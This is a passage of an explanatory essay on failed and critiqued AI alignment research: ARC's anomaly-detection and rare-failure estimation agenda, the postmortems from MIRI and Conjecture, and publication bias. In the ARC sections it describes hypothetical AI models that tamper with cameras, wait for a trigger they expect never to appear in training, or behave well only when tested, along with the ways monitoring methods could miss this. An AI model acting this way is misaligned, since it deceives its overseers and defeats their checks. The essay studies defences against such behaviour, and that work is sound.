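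At the time, ARC hoped to avoid drawing a strict line. An automatic search would build the explanation while the model trained, using up to a set percentage of the training compute. A loss function would reward the search for explaining the most important things first. The problem of directing this effort is called *capacity allocation*.

Matolcsi's example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without connecting the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would normally count as better. But a search rewarded for such connections could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never knew, before it reached anything about deception. The obvious remedy is to explain only what the model understands, but Matolcsi doubted that this had a clear meaning, especially for the tiny networks on which ARC was testing its ideas.

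ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe. A weaker model that developers trust might recognize any dangerous action if it had long enough to think. Researchers could combine this slow detector with the new model into one system and ask why that system rarely reports a catastrophe. They would then need to explain only the parts of the model that were relevant to the answer. Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there assumed that such a detector existed, but nobody had a plan for tracing the answer back through it.

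Some behavior also depends on things outside the network. A model that uses a search engine succeeds partly because of what is on the internet. People also often explain events by someone's goals. For example, they expect a shop to have food because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves. An explanation of the vault AI's behavior might need steps that refer to goals in this way. But "a competent AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond" fits equally well whether the AI is protecting the diamond or tampering with the cameras.

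### The difficulties with anomaly detection

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post of the sequence, Matolcsi begins with an easier version of the problem. Developers have a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one that normally gives the same answers. The task is to detect when the fast model is about to give a different answer, without running the slow one.

ARC's rough idea was to match up the parts of the two models that do equivalent work. Matolcsi thought this was hopeless in the worst case. For example, a fast, strong chess program and a slow one that searches every possible continuation of the game will often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine finding steps of the exhaustive search inside the fast program.

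Without a trusted model, ARC has to decide what counts as unusual. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which never happened in training, and the AI defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that such cases would cause false alarms, but expected them only in outlandish situations. He suspected that a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. Neither side could test its view, because ARC had no working algorithm.

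ARC proposed telling the cases apart by looking for incoherence, which half-finished tampering tends to produce. If an AI fakes the pictures on two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If the AI was guarding the diamond instead, deleting half of its actions may let the robber succeed, but the cameras will still agree.

Matolcsi thought this was clever and possibly useful, but saw several ways for it to fail. If an AI hired people to do the tampering, deleting some of its own actions wouldn't produce a half-finished result. A robber might also attack the cameras while the AI defends them, and deleting half of the defense would then leave one camera faked and make the honest AI look guilty. Trying every subset of the actions is slow, since 30 actions have more than a billion subsets, though he expected an efficient search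 could get around this. He also couldn't see what the idea had to do with heuristic arguments. It seemed to him that ARC had added it after realizing that the original proposal couldn't handle unfamiliar situations.

He had a simpler worry that a model waiting to betray its developers always acts, in a sense, for its usual reason, which is to gain power. In training that means behaving well, and later it may mean attacking.

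### The difficulties with rare failures

The third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, questions how far anyone can get by multiplying probabilities. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 prompts, each property turns up twice. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²

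But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue. If the three properties always occurred together, the chance of all three would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher than if they were independent. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so studying the network may not reveal it. ARC answered that the estimate only has to be as good as whatever the model itself has learned about the correlation. Matolcsi accepted this for some purposes, but pointed out that a model probably hasn't learned how often strange prompts will make it misbehave.

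Developers could instead use the estimate as a training signal. An attacker would look for kinds of input on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, and training would then push the estimate down. This resembles Redwood's adversarial training, except that the attacker doesn't have to find an actual failure. Matolcsi thought simple versions were worth trying. But a model could misbehave only in response to a trigger that no attacker can construct. In an old example of Christiano's, the model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, the very large number that also appeared in the debate work. Any source of inputs that people can build today would produce those factors with negligible probability, so the training signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise. ARC acknowledged the problem and had no solution.

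There was also little evidence that the method worked. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had compared searching for inputs that produce a rare output with extrapolating from the model's activations. The search did better on the small language models tested. Matolcsi liked the paper but called it a negative result for ARC's methods, since extrapolation was closer to ARC's ideas.

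His work led him back to ELK, the original problem. A model that is waiting for a signal may have its own estimate of how likely the signal is. Extracting that estimate would be very useful, but it requires getting the model to reveal information it is disposed to hide.

### The replies from ARC

One ARC researcher replied in the comments that the posts described the plan and ARC's usual responses well. The researcher's own view was that the strongest argument for the work didn't depend on the plan. A formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, the researcher argued, just as fully understanding how a network works would be. On this view, anomaly detection and low probability estimation were ways to test the framework, and ARC could revise them.

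This is a reasonable defense of basic research, but it makes failure harder to recognize, because almost any progress on the framework would count. Matolcsi made a narrower objection, asking for one valuable application that didn't require ARC to solve the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that there wasn't a compelling one, because any model realistic enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data. The researcher still thought it made sense to develop explanations first, since that would make the problem of empirical regularities easier to state, but agreed to give both some attention.

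Another commenter suggested that ARC might not need to design the trade-offs by hand. Ordinary training already sorts out which facts a model should memorize and which it should derive from something more general, and a search for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi replied that ordinary training only has to produce a model that performs well, while ARC's search would also have to uncover scheming that doesn't affect performance and ignore countless other things that don't affect it either.

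In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, gave bolder answers in the same thread. He wrote that in 2025 ARC had been prepared to treat even some facts of logic as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. That was alarming because the model's honesty might then be a brute fact too. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. Only data from outside the system can contain brute facts, and ARC prefers the simplest description of that data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be a very poor choice of brute fact.

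He also wrote that capacity allocation was no longer needed for explanations. ARC no longer tried to explain only the important parts of a network. A network with a trillion parameters should have one explanation of about the same size, which covers all the structure the network has learned and helps to answer any typical question about it. The explanation leaves out unstructured details, which a program computes when a question requires them. Researchers would still have to choose which facts about the data to learn, but he felt fairly good about that.

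These answers give Matolcsi the dividing line he had asked for, in principle. They get rid of capacity allocation by requiring a complete explanation, which is a much larger task, and Christiano acknowledged that the agenda now looks much more ambitious. On AIs that build other AIs, he agreed with the objection and said ARC does not promise that the new systems will be aligned. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

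### Competing with random testing

The new position grew out of a change of goal in 2025. ARC had been trying to produce good explanations without a standard for "good enough". It now asks whether an explanation lets a program estimate a network's average output at least as well as random testing would with the same amount of computing. ARC calls the conjecture that this is always possible the *matching sampling principle*. For any chosen error level ε, the estimate should meet two conditions:

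running time ≤ a constant × (1/ε²) × time to run the network once

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimate must be as accurate as 10,000 random tests and take about as long.

The estimate must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, the program must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a crude argument puts its average output at zero, and the program runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A pollster would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known cases and leaves the rest at zero. To reach 1, the program needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This requirement matters for a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

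The first detailed results concern networks that haven't learned anything. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights and random inputs. Their method calculates how averages, variances and more complicated correlations change from layer to layer. Take a neuron that adds two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on a bell curve, and replaces negative totals with zero. The total has a variance of 2, so the neuron's average output is

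√2 / √(2π) ≈ 0.56

and nobody has to run the network to find it. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent or bell-shaped, and the method has to keep track of how they differ.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as random testing when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than random testing. The researchers also proved, for a slightly different class of networks from the ones they tested, that their method outperforms random testing at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough.

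The method also did well on rare events, where ARC's earlier approach had been outperformed. With about as much computing as 5,695 random tests, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. Random testing with the same amount of computing is worse than guessing zero. This is the best evidence so far that low probability estimation can work, and Matolcsi didn't have it when he wrote his account.

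It doesn't address his main objections, though. A random network has no learned structure, so the explanation can be empty, and the inputs come from a known formula, so there are no empirical regularities. Both problems return once a network is trained on real data.

ARC has made less progress with trained networks. In the first post of his sequence, Matolcsi wrote that he would be impressed if ARC could explain small networks that find the second-largest number in a list. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, reports that the largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one ARC seriously attempted has 432, and ARC would consider matching random testing on that network a major breakthrough. Matolcsi contributed to *AlgZoo*.

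In 2026 ARC launched another contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better methods on random networks with eight hidden layers. In the announcement, ARC admits that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Unlike the ELK prize, the contest has a numerical score, so the main ranking doesn't depend on whether a judge finds a counterexample convincing. Entrants have also shared their methods, and *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) added fourteen more write-ups to an earlier survey when that phase closed in August.

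Mechanistic anomaly detection has meanwhile become optional. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from later in 2026, an ARC researcher writes that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. He says he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either, though many colleagues remain optimistic. He reports that ARC has spent very little time on real data, but he thinks the problem has become a set of definite technical questions. He argues that it is safe to learn about the outside world from samples because nothing has shaped the world to fool people, whereas training may have shaped a model to do so.

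The ELK problem also remains. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explained that a successful estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over, but that its estimate of the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when the model starts trying. This fails if no investigation would detect the takeover. ARC would then need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, as it did with the diamond.

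### What a former employee can add

Outsiders had already criticized ARC's ambitions. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an earlier overview by Hilton, asked for a less ambitious version with closer ties to other research, and ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda it had read. Outsiders could judge only the little that ARC had published, but Matolcsi knew which questions the team kept postponing. He reported that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance of success.

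Soon after the researcher joined ARC, he volunteered to write public explanations of its plans, but he never finished any while he was there. He couldn't describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them best. He apologized for not finishing them, which he thought was a large part of why ARC had published so little about its agenda.

This could mean that he had misunderstood the plan or that the plan wasn't clear. He warned readers that his posts probably contained serious misrepresentations. But Christiano's 2026 reply gives some support to the second reading, at least for capacity allocation, because he wrote that ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025". An organization may not know that one of its researchers spent a year there without understanding the plan, and its own report is unlikely to mention it.

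Matolcsi had reasons to be too pessimistic. He had just given up a job because he thought the plan wouldn't work, and if he was wrong, leaving was a serious mistake. He put the chance of success at roughly zero and was nervous about sounding overconfident. But he explained that the stakes were so high that if he had thought the chance was any larger, he would have felt he should go back to working there. That gave him a reason to keep his estimate low, so it is hard to take at face value. He also knew ARC's plans only up to January 2025, just before the change of goal.

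The former researcher had little to gain from attacking ARC. He praised the team and thought the research might still produce a useful technique. ARC supported the writing and announced the sequence on its blog. This makes his account more believable than an angry one, although someone who wants to stay on good terms with former colleagues may leave out complaints about them. He wrote almost entirely about ideas, so readers learn little about how ARC managed the work. Thomas Kwa, also a former insider, wrote an account of his time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

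ARC also has a stake in being optimistic. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back as executive director, advertised jobs, and put the chance of achieving the most ambitious goals at about 10%. He is confident that computational behavior has explanations, but thinks it is less likely than not that finding them for neural networks is practical. He added that if ARC fails, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, so some of this disagreement could be settled in 2027.

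## Organizations' reviews of their own research: MIRI and Conjecture

Matolcsi was free to describe ARC's plan, so he could explain in detail why he doubted it. In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that its main research program had largely failed, but it had kept the technical work secret, so readers had much less information about the failure.

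Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then realized that greater intelligence wouldn't make an AI moral, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it worked mainly on mathematical questions, such as how a system should reason about itself or about a world much larger than itself.

### The program MIRI began in 2017

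*Gradient descent*, the usual way of training neural networks, can produce a system that works even though no one understands how. In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained that from 2017 MIRI looked for an alternative that people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

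MIRI's researchers weren't trying to build anything that would compete with ordinary machine learning. Soares judged their work by *deconfusion*, his term for being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but no longer confuses a well-taught student. He admitted that, for the moment, he had mostly abstract arguments that MIRI was becoming less confused, and few working demonstrations to support them. Even so, nobody on the team expected the research to end soon.

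MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that a better theory of how to direct an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. MIRI couldn't tell in advance whether its discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, the two examples Soares compared. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory can't recognize a cat by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning.

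The policy also had more ordinary reasons behind it. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and researchers said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the question of how openly to discuss dangerous research. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get outside feedback and persuade donors, but he didn't discuss what other researchers would lose if the work failed.

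### What MIRI announced

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" in it to keep it as their main focus. Nine days later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected".

Soares defined failure by what two people expected, not by the result of a test. He named three possible causes and didn't choose between them: MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the subject might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Another group would need to know which, because it could try again if MIRI had executed a good idea badly but would be wasting its time if the theory was wrong. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue the project.

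MIRI's result is inconclusive by the standard used for Redwood's classifier. Redwood published enough about its training data and attacks for readers to see why its result was inconclusive, but readers have to rely on MIRI's own account of its work.

Soares also gave a reason for stopping that didn't depend on the cause. He thought the work was moving too slowly to be finished before someone built an AI as generally capable as a person. That can justify a change of plan, but it's hard to assess without knowing how far the team had got.

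In the announcement, MIRI said that some staff were leaving because the new direction didn't suit their skills. It expected MIRI as a whole to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving people out of the city during the pandemic. It didn't say how much of this went to the failed program, how many people had worked on it, what they had built, or what had finally changed the leaders' minds. MIRI's published papers don't make up for these omissions, because it warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

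As a result, another group could spend years on the same idea without knowing it had been tried. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argues that in some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what MIRI has tried or how it went.

MIRI could answer that a failed project may still contain dangerous ideas, and that checking for them before publication would take time away from better work. This is a fair reason to withhold the technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold how many people worked on the project or a general description of the obstacle that stopped them.

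Years later, a reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for this sort of information, suggesting that MIRI could at least give the hours spent on projects it considered too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no complete list of outputs and budgets because it wanted to be free to try unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one, not because of secrecy.

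When the reader asked about failures, the employee said that a large research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates overlap only with the end of the 2017 program, so this may have been a different project. The employee also thought that MIRI's estimates of its projects' chances had been fairly accurate, but didn't give any of them.

### MIRI's move into policy

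After the announcement, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and gave the 2017 program less support. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

The failed research only partly explains this. MIRI had become more pessimistic about everyone's technical work, not just its own, and some of its staff had found GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. MIRI was also surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger after ChatGPT came out. A dissenting note in Bourgon's update argued that MIRI's real advantage was still in research, which could support regulation by helping to set safety standards. The history on MIRI's website now covers the start of the 2017 program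 in one sentence.

### Thomas Kwa's account of a later project

Much more is public about a smaller MIRI project that ran from September 2022 to September 2023. One of its researchers described it in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue that some of his teammates joined. The dialogue shows how one attempt at deconfusion went from week to week, but it can't explain why the 2017 program failed.

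The team had three members at first, and three more joined during the year. Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They began by studying the *sharp left turn*, a scenario in which an AI's abilities extend to new situations but its good behavior doesn't. Later they tried to understand how an idealized goal-seeking mind would think. Kwa recalled that they would usually examine a problem for a few days to a few months, find that it was intractable or not what they wanted, and drop it.

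Jeremy Gillen, a teammate, described a typical case. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with a *Bayes net*, a network that represents which facts depend on which. The agent could replace a rough part of the network with a more detailed one without changing the goal. Then another teammate, Peter Barnett, noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To do that, it would have to predict its own future planning, which meant including itself in its model. Gillen patched only some of the problems. He came away with more respect for earlier theoretical work on self-reference, but no insight that would be new to other people.

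The team was also trying to learn Soares's method, which starts from two conflicting intuitions. Researchers are supposed to work on concrete cases and attempt proofs until the conflict goes away. In one exercise, a driver passes a cliff and feels that he could have swerved off it, though in a deterministic universe he couldn't have. Kwa thought this example came down to the meaning of "could". He felt he had become better at working through such puzzles but had never learned to find promising ones.

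Kwa was disappointed with the results and blamed several things. The project didn't produce enough concrete problems, so the team rarely found out whether it was on the right track. Nobody on the team had much research experience. Communication with Soares was difficult, and Kwa often felt unable to disagree with him. Kwa once asked which other projects Soares would approve of and worked on two of them on and off for a few months, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either.

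Secrecy made this worse. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were too close to ideas that could make AI more capable. The researchers needed his permission to pass on anything he did share. Because they were there to absorb his way of thinking, they often couldn't tell which of their ideas were partly his, so they shared very little. When they talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner had he heard them earlier.

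In 2018 Soares predicted that closed research would help MIRI's researchers think freely and make faster progress. Kwa's experience is evidence against this for junior researchers, who depend on their adviser's ideas and on outside criticism. Kwa also argued that a team that is stuck probably has few dangerous secrets, and could publish until it starts getting impressive results.

His teammates agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but they agreed on little else. Gillen had learned more in about six months than at any other time in his life. He thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable, though he guessed that poor communication had made the project about half as fast. He found Kwa's complaint about concrete problems odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of what they were there to learn. Barnett's view was in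 between. He remembered a marked improvement around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted, but it was "too little, too late".

Soares replied after skimming parts of the dialogue. As he remembered it, Vivek Hebbar, one of the original three, had asked him to mentor the group. He was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his time, and the occasional visits were a compromise that neither side liked. As for the side projects, he said he had been trying to teach Kwa to follow his own curiosity. He wrote that if he had seen a way to solve alignment with concrete experiments on a small language model, he would have been doing them himself.

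This explains the strange schedule but doesn't address the ideas Soares withheld. Kwa agreed that Soares had warned him his time would be limited. The two accounts are compatible on most facts and mainly differ over whether the project's difficulties were avoidable mistakes or known drawbacks of a project that was unlikely to succeed. A MIRI research manager later wrote on the forum that Soares wasn't directly managing any staff and that new researchers would report to her by default.

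### Conjecture's first eight months

Conjecture, an alignment company with an office in London, reviewed its own work much sooner. It started in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. That November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* that most of the company's efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

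They went through the company's work one line at a time:

| Line of work | Main output | Conjecture's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A paper proposing *polytopes*, rather than neurons, as a possible basic unit of neural networks | Practical value negligible so far, and too much time spent on polishing |
| Theory of language models | *Simulators*, a popular post offering a new way to think about models like GPT | Perhaps sharpened some people's intuitions, but didn't help experienced researchers |
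| Epistemology | Posts on why alignment is hard and why it needs many approaches | Pointed at the hard problem without making progress on it |
| Infrastructure | Software for running and studying large language models | Comparable to that of many large labs, but only a means to an end |
| Secrecy policy | Published rules for handling ideas that might speed up dangerous AI | No other organization had publicly committed to anything similar |

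Conjecture liked its polytope paper but saw little progress on alignment in it. The team found that polytopes, which are regions of a network's activations, mixed unrelated meanings less than single neurons did. They were pleased with this new result and the fresh perspective it offered, but Leahy and colleagues concluded that it let researchers do almost nothing they couldn't do before.

That question is worth asking of any interpretability paper. DeepMind's team asked a similar question about sparse autoencoders in 2025, but also compared them with a simpler method, which made its answer more precise.

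The company's overall standard was much higher. It wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works", and it measured itself against the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Almost any eight-month-old research group would fail that test, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether Conjecture was doing better or worse than others. MIRI's leaders had worked on the problem for far longer and were no happier with their progress.

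Conjecture's criticisms of how it worked are more informative. It said it had spent months on *Simulators* when it could have run short projects to settle specific disagreements, and that senior staff had lost research time to fundraising. It had also spent a few months making its research easier for funders to follow, but later decided that this had slowed the work and helped less than expected. Leahy and colleagues admitted that they had also polished the research to avoid embarrassing themselves.

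### What Conjecture changed

By the time the review came out, Conjecture had already moved from long projects to short cycles and planned to publish rougher work more often. It was also drafting a single research agenda to replace its separate bets, setting up a product business called Lemma Labs, and putting more effort into cooperating with other labs.

The faster cycles follow from the complaints about polish. As evidence that they worked, the company reported that its interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. But this was its own impression, and a new team would normally learn faster once it had finished hiring and building its tools. Alex Flint thought real progress had usually come from staring at a problem for a long time. He asked on the Alignment Forum how the company chose what to do in a two-week sprint, but got no reply there.

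Conjecture's product business was more about money than research. The company didn't think alignment funders could pay for its plans, and it wished it had turned to products and venture capital earlier. Ben Pace, another commenter, thought this might be "the beginning of the end". He guessed that the company could take three to five years to become clearly profitable and might have lost its focus on alignment by then. Leahy and colleagues had promised that product work wouldn't take resources from research, but they had just described how raising money had done so.

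Pace was otherwise fairly complimentary. He appreciated that the company distinguished between shipping things it liked and making progress, and he found it more competent than he had expected. But he thought its attempts to get labs to cooperate were misguided, because they seemed to put people at ease when someone ought to tell them that their work might be dangerous. Neel Nanda, who would later lead DeepMind's move away from SAEs, disagreed because he thought saying everything you believe can destroy cooperation that would benefit both sides. He also strongly supported publishing short, unpolished experiments, and agreed that Conjecture hadn't yet addressed the core of alignment.

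### Refine

Refine, one of Conjecture's projects, had a target that was easier to check. The three-month paid program in London was meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas, instead of more people working on established ones. Its organizer, Adam Shimi, published a separate postmortem, *What I Learned Running Refine*, the day after the company's review.

Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment. Shimi scored this as zero out of five.

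He blamed himself for not pursuing the program's goal hard enough. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also fell short on at least one of the traits he now thinks independent researchers need, such as generating their own ideas or coping with the insecurity of working alone. He would also have spent more of the program on exercises and on finding flaws in participants' models of alignment.

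These are sensible suggestions, but a result from five people can't show that they would have helped. Suppose that even a very well-run program gives each participant a one in ten chance of developing a radically new agenda. The chance that all five miss is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so the program would score zero more often than not. Someone who discussed the program with Shimi later made a similar point, that the score was a little harsh because genuinely new directions are rare even when everything goes well. When a reader asked for figures from comparable programs, Shimi didn't know of any, so he had no baseline either.

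He had stronger evidence that the program was useful in other ways. The participants wrote roughly 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the program and that it had helped them more than what they would otherwise have been doing.

Shimi decided not to run it again, only partly because of the score. Other programs were already training alignment researchers, and he had come to doubt the goal of creating new ones, because he argued that it leaves the question of how to solve alignment to the next generation. He preferred to work on that question directly with his epistemology team, although the company had just concluded that the team's work had mostly pointed out the problem.

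### Two small projects

Small projects can fail for reasons that have little to do with alignment research. *Retrospective: Lessons from the Failed Alignment Startup AISafety.com* (2023) describes how Søren Elverlin put about $55,000 of his own money into a company that would automate office work with GPT-3 and study where the model went wrong. He had estimated a 20% chance of success. After 18 months, his main customer chose a project of its own, Microsoft was preparing to compete, and tests on GPT-4 suggested that the errors he wanted to study came from GPT-3's limited abilities, not from a general weakness in strategic reasoning. This negative result would have undermined the research even if the customer had signed. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2026) describes a program of up to five weeks on the hardest parts of alignment, which drew 298 applicants but only about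 15 participants. It started two weeks late and in disarray. The organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then found that nobody else on the team could write it. Custom software for reviewing applications also took days to fix, and the study guides were much harder to write than expected. Next time, the organizer plans to promise feedback to only 50 people and allow at least three months for preparation. A commenter suggested the simpler fix of starting on time and sending the feedback a month after the program.

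## What such accounts tend to leave out, and whether writing them helps

Nobody knows how many alignment projects ended without a published postmortem, because no register lists projects when they start. Social scientists have found ways to count the results missing from their own literature, and their figures give some idea of what the published alignment postmortems may be missing.

### Projects that nobody writes up

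*Publication bias* means that a study's chance of being published depends on its results. Psychologists can measure it with *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported a paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

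Suppose the true success rate is 44% and every success gets published. Out of 100 studies, 44 succeed and 56 fail. For successes to make up 96% of the published papers, only about two of the 56 failures can appear:

44 / (44 + 2) ≈ 0.96

That is a rough upper limit on the loss, because researchers may have published some of the missing failures as successes by choosing a favorable analysis, and they may test riskier hypotheses when a journal has promised to publish whatever the result.

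*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) tracked a complete list of 221 survey experiments, published and unpublished, that an American grant program had approved after review and funded. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, but only 20% of those with null results, where the data didn't support most of the hypotheses. The researchers who ran the experiments never wrote up 65% of the null results, so journal rejection wasn't the main reason they went unpublished.

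Twenty-six of these researchers explained why in detail. Fifteen thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other work. The other two had since published papers that supported their original hypotheses using smaller and less representative samples.

The problem has since shrunk, at least in this program. *Knowledge Production Processes* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2023) surveyed people who had applied between 2012 and 2018 and found that 28% of the funded projects with null results had not been written up. Once researchers submitted a paper, its chance of publication was about the same whatever the result. The 28% comes from only 46 projects, and the two studies classified results slightly differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The published version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*,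 also reports a substantial decline. Outside this program, however, *Ending publication bias*, a joint statement on how to fix the problem, calls earlier efforts fragmentary and largely unsuccessful.

Alignment researchers can post on a forum without an editor's approval, which should help anyone in the position of the fifteen but doesn't help the nine who had moved on. Moniz and colleagues also followed applicants who were refused a grant and went ahead anyway, usually with cheaper data. These applicants left 41% of their null results unwritten. The difference between them and the funded researchers could be chance, but people may plausibly be quicker to forget a project that cost them less. If so, the alignment record is probably thinnest for small projects by students and independent researchers.

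The teams in the main cases on record had also already publicized their work, so silence would have been noticeable. Redwood had an optimistic announcement to correct, DeepMind had publicly released hundreds of sparse autoencoders, and ARC had 197 contest entries to answer. A team that abandons an idea it never made public doesn't face that pressure.

### What successful papers omit

Machine learning has no equivalent of the grant program's list, but *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) closely examines one area of the field, the many attempts to solve partial differential equations faster with neural networks. Physicists use these equations to describe things like the flow of air and water, and standard programs solve them accurately but slowly.

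McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of papers from this field and found 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. In a separate search, they found 82 papers that compared a neural network's speed with a standard program's. The network was faster in 76 of them, but 60 of those 76 comparisons were unfair. Often the researchers had compared a fast, rough network with a slow, precise program, when running the program at lower precision could have made it many times faster too.

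When the two physicists repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines, the standard program did better in seven. The most cited paper's thousandfold speedup shrank to sevenfold.

They also found a way to measure what papers leave out. One popular type of network is known to be slower than standard programs at this job, but of 60 papers that used it, only seven mentioned the comparison anywhere. Of the 76 papers where the network seemed to do better, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

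McGreivy and Hakim studied one subfield, and they describe their findings as evidence of biased reporting, not proof. Still, the findings show why a team can start a project with too much confidence. Kantamneni and colleagues nearly made the same mistake with sparse autoencoders. An alignment team that settles for a weak baseline may build on a method for years before anyone writes a postmortem.

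Negative results remain scarce even though outlets for them have existed for some time. *Position* notes that a journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning has had little activity in recent years. *Reproducibility* (2025) adds that the shortage also makes it harder for people who work on AI policy to learn what AI systems can't do.

### Knowing how it ended

A team writing a postmortem has to reconstruct what it knew before the result came in. Fischhoff (1975) is the classic evidence that people do this badly. Participants read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas on the northern frontier of Bengal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so three of the four were misinformed.

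People who were told an outcome tended to rate it as more likely than people who weren't, even when it was false. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts in the account they thought were relevant, which matters for postmortems because writing one is mostly choosing the relevant facts. The contractors' habit of repeating one trick looked like an obvious warning after Redwood's classifier failed, but it might have been mentioned only briefly if the classifier had succeeded.

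In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this experiment, with 890 people, and two failures, including one from 2025.

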